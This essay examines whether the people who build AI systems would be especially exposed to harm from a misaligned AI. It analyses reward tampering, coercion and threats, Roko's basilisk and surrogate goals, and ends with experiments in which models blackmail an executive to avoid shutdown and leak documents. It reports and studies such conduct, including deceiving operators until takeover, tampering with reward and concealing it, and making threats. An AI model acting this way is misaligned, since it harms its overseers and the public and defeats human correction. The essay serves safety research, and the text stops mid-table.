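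Training may also produce goals that have little to do with either helping or harming people. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* considers it quite plausible that an AI's unintended motivations will take little to satisfy. The main candidate is a desire for reward or for whatever else training selects. Such an AI would have its own reward in g and weights of zero on everyone. The paper suggests that developers give it what it wants as long as it behaves safely. If it did seize control, most people would be irrelevant to it, except those who could grant or withhold its reward.

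## Why the people who build a system might be more exposed than others

An AI that cared only about its own reward would still have a reason to control whoever could grant or withhold that reward, and those people are mostly builders. Researchers have made this point for about twenty years. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) cites a 2005 work in which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter discussed the possibility that an advanced AI would manipulate or threaten humans to get more reward from them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), whose lead author, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic, warns that having a human in the reward loop gives an AI an incentive "to coerce or harm them". *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) lists coercing human engineers with threats of violence or mind crime among the dangerous ways an AI could increase its reward.

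These brief remarks are about how an AI might get reward, not whether its builders would fare worse than everyone else. Four more arguments could support that broader claim, but anyone making them has to piece most of them together.

### Goals about particular people

Training might leave a system with a goal that refers to its builders.

1. Training rewards a system for satisfying particular people, namely its developers and the raters they hire.
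2. When training produces the wrong goal, the goal is usually a distorted version of what training rewarded, not something arbitrary.
3. A distorted version of "satisfy these people" may still be about these people.

Therefore, a misaligned AI is more likely to have goals about its builders than about most other people.

Much of this training uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions bring more reward. Michael Cohen, who studies such systems, described the purest case in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A person sits at a computer reporting how happy they are with the world, and an AI tries to make the world better according to that person. Many people fill this role for commercial systems, but they are not a cross-section of humanity. Cohen pointed out that ChatGPT's users could not enter rewards as they used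 it, so its developers must have supplied them during training. The rest of the argument, including its conclusion about builders, is a reconstruction.

Training an AI with rewards runs into trouble because the AI learns that something was good, but not what. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an idealised agent and finds that it can never distinguish the reward signal from what the signal represents. Cohen illustrates this with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the AI as a reward. The AI might conclude that its task is to improve the world, or that its task is to get a high number in front of the camera, since both fit everything it has seen.

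The same ambiguity affects goals about people. Suppose one overseer, Ana, scores all of a system's answers. "Satisfy Ana", "satisfy whoever has Ana's job" and "get a high number into the score file" would all earn the same rewards, so training can't rule any of them out. But if a thousand raters share the work and the system never learns which one is on duty, a goal about Ana alone no longer matches the rewards. Some feedback doesn't come from people. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) describes a training method in which another AI takes over the scoring from humans.

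A system's goals may also be mainly about its work. In AI 2027, a detailed scenario from 2025, a fictional company called OpenBrain trains an AI that ends up misaligned, with the goals of writing code that works, finding problems quickly and using computing power efficiently. An earlier model identifies as an assistant made by OpenBrain, but further training distorts that identity beyond recognition.

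The argument therefore gives some reason to expect goals about overseers in general, but little reason to expect goals about named individuals. Goals about overseers are also more likely to involve raters, many of whom work for outside contractors, than executives, who rarely score answers.

### Control of reward

If an AI does come to want the reward itself, the argument that Hutter raised applies.

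1. The AI wants to secure reward, or people's approval, far into the future.
2. Some people can withhold it or switch the AI off.
3. The AI is able to gain control over those people.

Therefore, it has a reason to control them, by force if necessary.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an agent that reasons well about how to get more reward will find that it can set the reward itself, because the reward is a number in a computer's memory. Its operators might notice and undo the change or turn the agent off, so its best plan is to deceive them until it has enough power to stop them from interfering, and then give itself the maximum reward forever.

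By the end of this plan, the AI can write its own reward and no longer needs to flatter, deceive or threaten an overseer to get her approval. She might still interfere, and killing her would prevent that more reliably than holding her captive. According to the University of Oxford's *future ai could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and his colleagues concluded that such an agent would outcompete people for energy, leaving none for growing food. In an article for The Decoder, they wrote that it would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. In that outcome, builders would die along with everyone else, and their extra exposure would be limited to the period of coercion beforehand, which might be short.

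The argument also depends on an AI wanting reward far into the future. Cohen discusses "myopic" agents, which choose whatever action brings the most reward at the next step and so have no reason to take over. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses when an agent has a reason to tamper with its reward and describes designs that remove that reason. But Everitt and his colleagues see no principled reason why an advanced system could not discover, as humans easily can, that tampering would increase its reward.

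Experiments on language models give the argument only limited support so far. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) reports that when Denison and colleagues deliberately gave models opportunities to tamper with their reward, the models did so in 45 of 32,768 trials. In seven of the 45, the model also tried to hide it. A separate study of reward-seeking models found no evidence of general self-preservation, or of a desire for reward beyond the current episode (the single task or run that a reward covers). A model without that desire has no reason to keep its overseers under control for years. A system that learns from tasks lasting months might be different.

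### Information about builders

An AI that wanted to control people would probably be better at controlling some than others.

1. To threaten, manipulate or copy a particular person effectively, an AI needs to know a great deal about them.
2. An AI that works inside a company knows more about the people there than about most other people.

Therefore, it can do these things to its builders more effectively than to others.

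In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's most advanced system, Agent-5, learns from the company's Slack messages and email and becomes better at office politics than any group of humans. It works out what evidence would lead its oversight committee to stop the project and makes sure none appears. An AI trying to make a digital copy of a particular person might also use such records, which could make a builder easier to reconstruct than a stranger. This is speculative, because nobody knows whether messages and documents contain enough information to reconstruct anyone.

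Knowing a lot about someone does not give an AI a motive to hurt them, though, and it makes gentle ways of influencing them more effective as well as threats. An AI has no need to threaten people who trust it. Agent-5 mostly gets its way by giving good advice and trading favours, and when the scenario mentions blackmail, the possible victim is a stubborn official, not an engineer.

Builders might not remain the people an AI knows best for long. In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-5 knows everything of consequence in the US government as well as in OpenBrain within a few months of its release to senior officials, and most people with access talk to it for hours a day. When the AIs kill everyone, robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies, so being a builder no longer makes someone easier to copy. Even without such technology, someone who confides in a chatbot every evening may have told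 it more about themselves than an engineer who sends it only code.

### Retaliation

An AI might also want its builders to suffer because it blames them.

1. An AI that learns from human writing learns the idea that people who do wrong deserve to suffer.
2. It comes to believe that its builders have wronged it, for example by confining it or altering its goals.
3. It acts on that belief.

Therefore, it makes its builders suffer.

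This argument is also a reconstruction, but parts of it have support. DiGiovanni's guide to s-risks notes that people commonly feel that those who break basic moral or social rules deserve to suffer, even beyond what deterrence requires, so an AI could pick up the idea from what people write. It could get the idea of targeting its maker from fiction such as *Frankenstein*, in which the creature takes revenge on the man who made it. *AI 2027* remarks that science-fiction tropes seem to show up in the behaviour of real AI systems, because language models infer what sort of character is supposed to be writing and continue as that character.

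The revenge argument would be the worst of these arguments for builders if it were correct, because no substitute would satisfy an AI that wanted revenge on a particular person.

However, an AI can learn an idea without adopting it. The same body of writing also contains mercy, gratitude to parents, and objections to punishing employees for their employer's decisions. To take severe revenge on its builders, an AI would have to keep the human desire for retribution but lose most of what normally restrains it, which would be a rather specific kind of near miss.

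It is also unclear whom such an AI would blame. It might resent users who mistreated it, governments that ordered its confinement or safety researchers who tested it, but be grateful to the engineers who built it. In Roko's basilisk, a well-known thought experiment about a vengeful AI, the AI threatens people who did not help to create it, so its builders would be the least at risk.

### Proximity

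Builders work closest to the system, which matters most if something goes wrong early.

1. An AI that turns against people starts with those it can reach.
2. The first people it can reach are its builders.
3. Some attempts go no further, because the AI fails or other people stop it.

Therefore, some outcomes harm builders and nobody else.

Inventors have often been the first victims of their own work. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, another supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky give the examples of Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer who died in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded, and Thomas Midgley, who got lead poisoning from the lead he insisted was safe. They use these cases to explain why engineers pursue dangerous projects, but the cases also illustrate the risk of working close to a dangerous technology.

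Builders might also remain unusually useful to an AI after a takeover. The argument from March 2026 holds that weaker AIs would keep people alive because they still needed human labour. If so, they would particularly need people who could run data centres and repair computers. Nobody seems to have applied that argument to builders, but it may be the best reason to expect an AI to keep them alive against their will. It would apply only until the AI had machines that could do the work.

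Unlike a rocket explosion, which damages what is nearby, software can reach anything on the same network. AFP's *Doomsday tech*, which the newspaper Prothom Alo carried in September 2026, mentions an OpenAI system that hacked into another organisation while operating outside human supervision. The target was Hugging Face, a repository of AI models.

Being within reach first may also make no difference. In *AI 2027*, the AIs spend years winning people's trust before they attack, and then most of humanity dies within hours. OpenBrain's staff are no worse off for having worked in the same building as the AIs. Harm can also spread far from its source, as it did when cars burning Midgley's leaded petrol exposed whole populations to lead.

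### From a goal about builders to builders who suffer

Information and proximity make it easier for an AI to harm its builders, but they matter little unless the AI has a motive. That motive has to come from its goals, its need for reward or labour, or a desire for revenge. Even a motive that concerns the builders leads to suffering only under fairly narrow conditions.

Suppose an AI values an overseer's approval at 10 units and has four ways to get something like it. Using invented figures on the same scale, leaving her free and earning her approval takes 3 units of effort, and holding her captive until she approves takes 2. Making an artificial substitute that approves of everything takes 1, and writing the approval directly into the record takes 0.1. The AI's choice depends on what it counts as approval, since an option that doesn't count takes effort and earns nothing.

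| What the AI wants | Free overseer | Captive overseer | Substitute | Direct entry | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's sincere approval | 7 | −2 | −1 | −0.1 | Earns her approval |
| Ana's approval, even under duress | 7 | 8 | −1 | −0.1 | Holds her captive |
| Approval from anyone in Ana's role | 7 | 8 | 9 | −0.1 | Replaces her |
| A high score in the record | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9.9 | Writes the score itself |

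Only one of these goals leads to captivity, and it is an odd one because it specifies exactly who must approve but not why. It resembles the crude measure that rewards survival but not comfort. Even with that goal, the AI might find it easier to deceive Ana into approving, and then she might be content.

With the last two goals, the AI no longer needs Ana. It could let her die, or kill her if she was in the way. *AI 2027* ends with something like the third row. After the real overseers are dead, bioengineered human-like creatures, which are to humans what corgis are to wolves, sit in office-like rooms, look at readouts and excitedly approve of everything, because this satisfies some of the AI's drives.

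A goal can also refer to a text. An AI's goal might be to follow the document in which its company sets out how it should behave, or its own distorted reading of that document. The AI would then not need the people who wrote the document to be alive, just as a court can apply a constitution whose writers died centuries ago.

Finally, a goal that does concern living builders may favour them. Training rewards systems for pleasing their overseers, so a system that learned to please only those few people might give them long and comfortable lives while neglecting everyone else. Some errors in such a goal would instead lead the system to hold them captive, but an argument that builders are more exposed should also count the cases in which being a builder is an advantage.

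### Individual exposure and share of the victims

Even if builders do face an extra risk, they may not be the main victims, because there are so few of them.

As an invented example, suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of an outcome in which everyone suffers, and an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of one in which only the builders do. An ordinary person's chance of suffering is then 1 in 10,000. A builder's is 1 − 0.9999², or almost exactly 2 in 10,000, which is about twice as high.

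The expected number of victims is the number of people affected multiplied by the probability. The outcome that affects everyone has 8 billion ÷ 10,000, or 800,000, expected victims, of whom 0.5 are builders. The outcome that affects only builders adds 5,000 ÷ 10,000, or another 0.5. Builders therefore make up about one of the 800,000 expected victims, even though each faces twice the risk that other people do.

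Let p be the probability that everyone suffers and q the probability that only builders do. If both are small, a builder is about 1 + q/p times as likely to suffer as anyone else. This ratio can be large even when the danger is slight. If p is one in a billion and q is one in ten million, builders are about 101 times as likely to suffer as other people, but each builder's chance is still only about one in ten million. Builders would make up half of the expected victims only if q were about 1.6 million times p.

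The same calculation can include the possibility that an AI would favour its builders. Let f be the fraction of outcomes with otherwise universal suffering in which the AI spares its builders. A builder's exposure is then about (1 − f)p + q, which is higher than an ordinary person's only if q is greater than fp. If p is 1 in 10,000 and f is one half, q has to exceed 1 in 20,000 for builders to be more exposed than other people. Nobody has a reliable estimate of p, q or f.

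Someone who wants to prevent as much suffering as possible should therefore focus on p unless q is vastly larger. A builder thinking about her own future also has reason to care about q.

### Asking AI leaders for their P(suffering)

People in the AI industry often ask one another for their "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The economist James Miller, in *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell*, proposes asking AI leaders for their "P(suffering)" too. He does not claim that builders are more exposed than others, and his appeal, if it works at all, works even if they face the same risk as everybody else.

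Miller thinks warnings about extinction have failed because leaders are used to similar warnings about nuclear war and climate change. Leaders may also see a technology that can kill everyone as a source of power they should acquire before their rivals. An AI that kept people in constant pain would be harder to see that way. He compares the fear of such an AI to the fear of hell, which led medieval nobles to pay for cathedrals and join crusades, and suggests that leaders would slow down if they imagined their own children living under it. He also thinks suffering risks lend themselves to definite rules, such as a ban on systems that can use pain or fear to control people.

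Miller also makes an argument about the self-interest of older leaders. A selfish person near the end of life loses only a few years if AI kills everyone, but might gain an enormous number if AI cures ageing in time, and so has reason to hurry. Miller knows the temptation himself. *AI Is Going To Kill Us All—or Save Me* describes his stroke at 57 and how his health crisis became entangled with his fears about AI. He argues that adding suffering to the calculation makes hurrying a bad bet.

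Whether the extra exposure gives a leader reason to slow down depends on how bad the suffering would be. Suppose that hurrying raises a leader's chance of a very long life from 10 to 30 per cent, but also brings a 1 in 10,000 risk of suffering that caution would avoid. Hurrying is then not worth the risk only if the suffering would be more than 2,000 times as bad as the long life would be good. If being a builder doubles the risk, the threshold falls to 1,000. A leader who doubts that anything could be a thousand times as bad as a long life is good will still hurry, while one who thinks nothing could compensate for the worst suffering will not hurry even at the lower risk.

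One reader of Miller's post did not believe that warnings were failing because listeners needed to hear of something worse than their own deaths and those of all their children. The reader also thought that s-risks were even more speculative than extinction, and that comparisons with hell would make them easier to dismiss as religious prophecy in scientific language. Miller, who agrees that suffering is less likely than extinction, answered that a religious association might help with the Trump administration. He also said that talk of extinction makes powerful people stop listening, and recalled that when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Senate that AI might kill everyone, his audience thought he was talking about jobs. The reader replied that the threat of extinction has moved many people to act on climate change.

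Events in 2026 count somewhat against Miller's view that warnings of death do not work. AFP reports that in July more than 1,000 technology employees, including Anthropic's chief executive, called for a coordinated slowdown in developing the most advanced systems, and that in August OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks. These steps did not end the race. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade but remain "locked in a race to get there first". Evan Hubinger, a safety executive who stayed at the company, put the risk at more than 10 per cent over the next ten years.

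Soares and Yudkowsky offer several explanations for why people with such beliefs carry on. Some builders have grown used to enormous risks, and some are too hopeful about a favourite solution. Others may accept the arguments without feeling that the arguments apply to their own families. If that is the main obstacle, a more vivid danger could help, as Miller hopes, but people could just as easily learn to quote its probability calmly too. A P(suffering) would be even harder to interpret than a p(doom), and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that inside a laboratory, a p(doom) of 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

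Soares and Yudkowsky also mention incentives, although they don't think they are the main explanation. An engineer may expect AI to kill everyone whether or not she works on it. Resigning would cost her a large salary and hardly change her chance of survival. It would also hardly change her chance of escaping an outcome in which everyone suffers.

An extra risk to builders would change this calculation, because an engineer might be able to avoid it by leaving. Leaving would protect her less if the AI also blamed former employees, or still had years of their messages. Even if leaving did protect her, it would not necessarily make the project safer, since the most worried people would leave first and the company could replace them with people who worried less.

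## Threats and punishment: what game theory says about who is targeted

An AI that wanted no revenge on its builders might still hurt people, or threaten to, in order to change what someone does next. In *National Security Strategy*, the political scientist Branislav Slantchev (2014) treats threats as conditional moves meant either to stop someone from acting (deterrence) or to make them act (compellence). An AI might threaten its engineers to deter them from shutting it down, or to compel them to give it more computing power.

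### The decision-maker and the hostage

A threat requires a decision-maker who can grant the demand and a victim, who may be someone else. The victim may have no power and have done nothing wrong. A kidnapper, for example, threatens a child because her parents have the money he wants and care what happens to her.

Builders are the obvious people to threaten if an AI is trying to get something from its company, because they make the decisions. An engineer may know how to copy the system to an outside computer, and an executive may be able to call off a shutdown. Most people can do neither, so threatening them directly would be pointless. The AI could threaten to hurt the engineer, but she has to be fit to work, so threatening her family might be more effective. It could also threaten to reveal a secret, as some current models have done in experiments.

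This extra risk to builders, like coercion for reward, would probably end once the AI could simply take what it wanted. Companies can also make threats less useful by requiring several people to approve any copying of the system, so that an AI gains little by frightening one of them. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide lists better security within AI laboratories among the more robust ways to reduce s-risks.

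### A threat game with numbers

Suppose that complying with a demand leaves the target 10 points worse off and the threatener 10 points better off. Carrying out the threat leaves the target 100 points worse off and the threatener 1 point worse off. The threatener first decides whether to make the threat. The target then complies or refuses, and if it refuses, the threatener decides whether to carry out the threat.

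| Outcome | Target | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| The target complies | −10 | +10 |
| The target refuses and the threatener backs down | 0 | 0 |
| The target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat | −100 | −1 |

Game theorists solve a game like this by starting at the end. Once the target has refused, carrying out the threat only lowers the threatener's payoff by 1, so it backs down. A target who knows this will refuse. The threat is empty, even though carrying it out would hurt the target a hundred times as much as the threatener.

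Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, saw this built-in implausibility as the blackmailer's main problem and listed four ways round it. Blackmailers can bind themselves irrevocably to the threat, put up a forfeit they lose by backing down, make the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. Here a forfeit of 2 would be enough, because the blackmailer would then lose more by backing down than by going ahead. An AI might bind itself by building a second system to carry out the threat automatically and letting the target inspect the code. A spiteful AI would not need to bind itself, since it would want to cause the harm anyway.

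A threatener may also care about its reputation. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that in practice a threat can signal to people other than its target. In this game, a threatener loses 1 by carrying out a threat, but it gains overall if doing so makes one later target more than 10 percentage points more likely to hand over 10.

Let p be the probability that the threatener carries out the threat after a refusal. The target loses 100p on average by refusing and 10 by complying, so it does better to comply if p is above 10 per cent. The threatener can therefore get its way even if it would probably back down.

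A threatener has no incentive to threaten a target known never to comply, because it would gain nothing and would lose 1 if it had committed itself to carrying out the threat. If it makes no threat, neither side loses anything.

A policy of refusing threats works only if the threatener learns of it before committing itself. Suppose a target loses 10 by complying with a threat and 100 if the threat is carried out. If it always complied, it would face one threat a year and lose 10 a year. If refusal deters 95 per cent of those threats and the threateners carry out the rest, the target loses an average of 5 a year. If refusal deters only 80 per cent, the target loses an average of 20. In this example, refusal is better only if it deters more than 90 per cent of threats.

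When a threat succeeds, the threatener doesn't need to carry it out, so the threatened suffering doesn't happen. The suffering happens when the two sides misjudge each other, or when a threatener carries out one threat to make the next more convincing.

### Blackmailing an aligned AI

If a company builds an AI that protects people, another AI with different goals could threaten those people to get resources from the first. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* considers an AI that controls important resources and has learned what humans want. Another AI might try to extort resources from it by threatening to do whatever would violate human preferences most, such as killing people.

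The threat would then target the general public. If the aligned AI cares equally about everyone, a threat against eight billion people matters 1.6 million times as much to it as the same threat against five thousand builders. If the AI counts harm to the builders as 100 and the loss from complying as 10, it should comply when the threatener is more than 10 per cent likely to go ahead. Harm to everyone would count as 160 million, so the AI should comply even if that likelihood is only just above one in 16 million. A threatener that could reach everyone would have little reason to single out the builders, unless the AI cared especially about them, for instance because its company had trained it to be loyal.

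The threatener might also create digital minds and threaten to mistreat them. There could be enough of these minds to make the outcome an s-risk, but the threat would work only if the aligned AI believed they could suffer.

Such blackmail is possible only if somebody aligns a powerful AI, a rival AI becomes powerful before the first can prevent it, and the rival prefers blackmail to trade or theft. If no powerful AI cared about people, they would be useless as hostages in a dispute between AIs. Successful alignment would therefore create an incentive to threaten people that does not exist when alignment fails everywhere, although an aligned AI would also be the best protection people had.

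### Roko's basilisk

The best-known story about an AI that punishes people concerns a different group, those who knew about existential risks but did not give all their disposable income to reducing them. A user called Roko posted it in July 2010 on Less Wrong, a community blog founded by Yudkowsky. According to the reference article *Roko's basilisk*, Roko imagined that humanity had built a superintelligence that faithfully pursued human values. Such an AI would want to have existed as early as possible, so it might have committed itself to punishing people who had not given all they could. Anyone who foresaw this would have a reason to give more.

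Roko was arguing against building an AI that reasoned in this way. His argument is called Roko's basilisk, after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because just hearing it was supposed to put a person at risk. In the popular version, which *Explaining Roko's Basilisk (2020)* retells, the AI coerces people into building it by threatening to punish copies of them.

The threat targets people who knew and did not help, so even if the argument were sound, it would imply that builders are less exposed than others. Under Roko's original wording, an engineer who knew about existential risks and kept part of her salary could still be punished, but for holding back money rather than for building the AI.

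The argument depends on the unusual idea that a future threat could influence the past. In one game, two players each get $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. Causal decision theory, under which only a choice's effects matter, recommends defecting, because that pays more whatever the other player does. But if the players are exact copies of each other, they will make the same choice, so either both get $10 or both get $1. Yudkowsky had proposed a theory that recommends cooperating in such cases. Roko applied similar reasoning to a person who could accurately predict a future AI. The AI's decision to punish and the person's decision to help would then be linked, even though the AI did not exist yet.

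The simplest objection is that punishment after the fact gains the AI nothing. By the time the AI exists, people have already helped or failed to help. Like a threatener whose target has refused, it would only waste resources by carrying out the threat.

Yudkowsky argued in 2014 that even the more exotic decision theories do not make the threat credible. The AI would do best if people believed in the punishment and it then punished nobody. Ruling that out would require knowing an enormous amount about how the AI made decisions, and Yudkowsky thought nobody on Earth knew enough. He also argued that a sensible agent would accept mutually beneficial deals of this kind but ignore all blackmail, which would remove the reason for making the threat. An AI that tortured people to speed up its own creation would hardly be pursuing human values.

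Another standard objection is that the threats from different imagined AIs cancel out. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* calls the argument a transhumanist Pascal's wager, a comparison that *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* also makes. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because so much is at stake if God exists, and critics reply that a different god might punish that belief. Similarly, one possible AI might punish people who failed to help it, and another might punish those who did help. If each has a one in a billion chance of existing, helping exchanges one risk for the other. The risks cancel exactly only if they are equal, and a defender of the argument might say that an AI is more likely to punish people for delaying it than for helping it. The defender would still have to explain why an AI would punish anyone once it existed.

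Less Wrong's users generally rejected the argument, as *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* stresses. Yudkowsky nevertheless deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years. This drew far more attention to the argument and led outsiders to assume that the community believed it. He later said he had been wrong to shout at Roko and had never thought the original scenario was right.

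### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is meant to ensure that if a threat fails and is carried out, nobody is hurt. In Baumann's example, Alice cares about money but cares more about staying alive, so Bob can extort money from her by threatening to kill her. She therefore gives herself a strong aversion to the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob now threatens to make the sphere instead. If she refuses and he carries out his threat, he makes the sphere and she stays alive.

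A surrogate goal can leave the payoffs in the threat game unchanged. The AI counts the sphere as a loss of 100, and the threatener loses 1 by making it, but no hostage suffers. The AI may still comply and lose 10, because a surrogate goal is meant to make failed threats harmless and does not prevent extortion.

This resembles the decoy term that Yudkowsky considered as protection against sign flips, and it has the same weakness. An agent that cares about platinum spheres has a reason to remove that concern, because it attracts threats. Baumann does not consider the problem insurmountable. He thinks the agent could also care about keeping its goals as they are, or could use a decision theory that chooses the best overall policy and sticks to it.

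A surrogate goal must also not distort ordinary decisions, which is why Baumann chose an object that hardly ever occurs. An agent could instead care about spheres only when somebody made one to carry out a threat, but it would then have to distinguish threats from ordinary offers of trade, which is difficult. Bob might also threaten both to kill Alice and to make the sphere. Baumann suggests that larger spheres should count as worse, so that a threatener who wants a stronger threat can threaten to make a bigger sphere and leave Alice alone.

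Bob has to believe that Alice has really changed her goals. If he thinks she is pretending, he will go back to threatening her life. He might be able to check an AI's goals by running a faithful simulation of it, but he can't do that with Alice.

The new threat should also be about as attractive to Bob as the old one. If making spheres is much cheaper than committing murders, Alice has made extortion easier. If it is much more expensive, Bob may ignore the spheres, or punish Alice to discourage others from adopting such goals. The balance could change with the price of platinum. Baumann's later post, *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, adds the problem of private information, since the two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive each threat is.

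Baumann doubts that humans can easily adopt surrogate goals themselves. Such goals might therefore protect the public when someone blackmails an aligned AI, but would do little for an engineer whom an AI threatened directly.

Researchers have begun to test the idea on language models. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. For example, a rival might threaten to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the user's business, or to burn $100. They wanted the model to give in to both kinds of threat equally often.

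Simply explaining surrogate goals in a prompt worked badly. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, worked much better. So did a three-step method in which the model detected a threat to burn money, translated it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and answered the translation in a fresh context. The fresh context left out the information that only money would burn, which might have made the model less likely to give in. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In situations that involved burning money but no threat, it changed the model's choices by at most about 1 to 5 per cent, depending on the model, compared with about 9 per cent for fine-tuning.

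These experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now old models. The scenarios were also unusually simple, since every threat to burn money had an obvious counterpart and the model could only give in or refuse. If the model could also fight back, or if the threat affected a third party, the equivalent response would be much harder to identify.

### Making failed bargains less harmful

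Surrogate goals are a special case of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that is certain to leave everyone at least as well off. Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* with two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country lets a commission of experts decide whether to send an army to claim the desert, and if both commissions send one, there is a war.

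The two parliaments could instead agree that each commission may send only its leader, unarmed, and must treat a clash between the leaders as if it were as bad as a war. The commissions then face a game with the same structure as before, so they should make the same demands. If those demands would have led to war, they now lead to a harmless confrontation. Neither parliament has to estimate how likely the war was or agree on a fair division of the desert. But both parliaments have to assume that the commissions will play two games with the same structure in the same way. There may also be several safe improvements that favour different sides, in which case the parliaments have to bargain over which to choose.

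In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) ask when selfish agents would adopt safe Pareto improvements. In their example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting between their users. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first user and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both users get 0. Each assistant may insist on its own user's favourite because it expects the other to give way.

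A renegotiation program makes the same demand but adds a fallback. If the demands clash and the other program offers the same fallback, both choose slot 3. Under fairly mild assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player always expects to do at least as well with a renegotiation program as with any other. Each can also secure at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome, meaning one in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. In the threat game, the target's worst efficient outcome is paying 10, so a guarantee of this kind would rule out the loss of 100 but not the extortion.

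These results apply to an idealised setting in which programs can read each other's source code exactly. Players must also expect no punishment for offering to renegotiate. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study promises that are easier to check, because anyone watching the game can see whether a player has broken them. One kind is disarmament, a promise not to use certain actions.

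### Bargaining that resists threats

Some ways of dividing resources reward threats even if nobody carries them out. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule, maximises the product of what each side gains compared with having no deal. If two agents are dividing 100 units and get nothing without a deal, each receives 50. Suppose one of them can credibly threaten to make the other lose 40 if there is no deal. If the target receives y, the product is (100 − y)(y + 40), which is largest when y is 30. The threatener then gets 70, which is 20 more than it would get without the threat.

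A proposed alternative called the ROSE value averages the results that would follow if each side in turn had the initiative. In this example, whichever side had the initiative would take all 100 units, so each side averages 50, with or without the threat. A threatener can still gain under this rule by making the harm depend on how the target responds, but its gain is limited by what it could get for itself and does not grow with the harm it could do. Such a threat is also hard to distinguish from a legitimate offer, like a promise to pay for a service. And nobody has shown that powerful AIs would adopt the rule.

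An agent can also discourage threats without refusing every time. In the threat game, suppose the threatener is certain to carry out its threat if refused, and the target complies with probability c. The threatener expects 10c − (1 − c), or 11c − 1, which is positive only if c is above 1/11. A target known to comply 9 per cent of the time therefore makes the threat slightly unprofitable. But a threatener that commits to only an 11 per cent chance of carrying out the threat loses less from refusals, and the target then has to comply no more than about 1 per cent of the time to deter it.

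All these policies have to be visible to the other side before it commits itself. If two AIs each bind themselves to demand 70 per cent of the same resource before either can inspect the other's commitment, they will come into conflict even though neither wanted it. Better inspection may help, but it can also make threats more credible. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving (2025)* summarises earlier work on agents that can give up some of their payoff to simulate each other. Simulation can lead to cooperation when distrust is the only obstacle, but it can also leave agents worse off by enabling new threats.

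When current models act as rival powers, they already make threats, but these mostly fail. *AI Arms and Influence (2026)* put models in simulated nuclear crises and counted 285 explicit conditional threats. The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them, or 27 per cent. GPT-5.2 made 241 threats and often did not back them up, while Claude made 34 and matched its actions to them more closely. Opponents de-escalated about equally often after either model's threats, but they explicitly considered whether the model making the threat had shown it was willing to act. In crises with deadlines, GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive and won all three of its matches against Claude.

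Some opponents may have de-escalated for other reasons, so the threats may have worked less than 27 per cent of the time. Yet threats can be worth making even at that rate. With the payoffs in the threat game, a threatener that carried out every threat that failed would gain 0.27 × 10 − 0.73 × 1, or about 2 per threat on average, while the target would lose about 76. A rational AI could therefore keep making threats even if nearly three in four failed, and the hostages would suffer after each failure.

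## What experiments and incidents with current AI systems show

The models that made threats in simulated nuclear crises were playing rival states. Other experiments have placed a model inside an organisation and given it a reason to act against someone who works there. In the best known, which Anthropic published in June 2025, leading models blackmailed an executive who was about to replace them.

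### The executive who planned to replace the model

VentureBeat's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate against executives* describes a test in which Claude worked as an agent for a fictional company and had access to its email. The emails showed that an executive called Kyle Johnson was having an affair and was going to shut Claude down at 5 p.m. that day. Claude wrote to Johnson that it would send details of the affair to the board and others unless he cancelled the shutdown.

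Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Johnson in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Anthropic calls this agentic misalignment, in which a model acting on its own harms the organisation it works for to protect itself or pursue a goal.

The model in the scenario was about to be replaced, and the company's new direction conflicted with the goal in its instructions. The researchers found that either pressure alone was enough to produce harmful behaviour. In one version the replacement shared the model's goal, so only the model's survival was at stake, and models still resorted to blackmail. In a separate test set at a military contractor, all 16 models leaked confidential documents at least occasionally because of a goal conflict, even when nobody threatened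 to replace them.

Smaller models seem to need both pressures. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, a replication from April 2026, ran each condition 100 times. These are the blackmail rates for three of the models:

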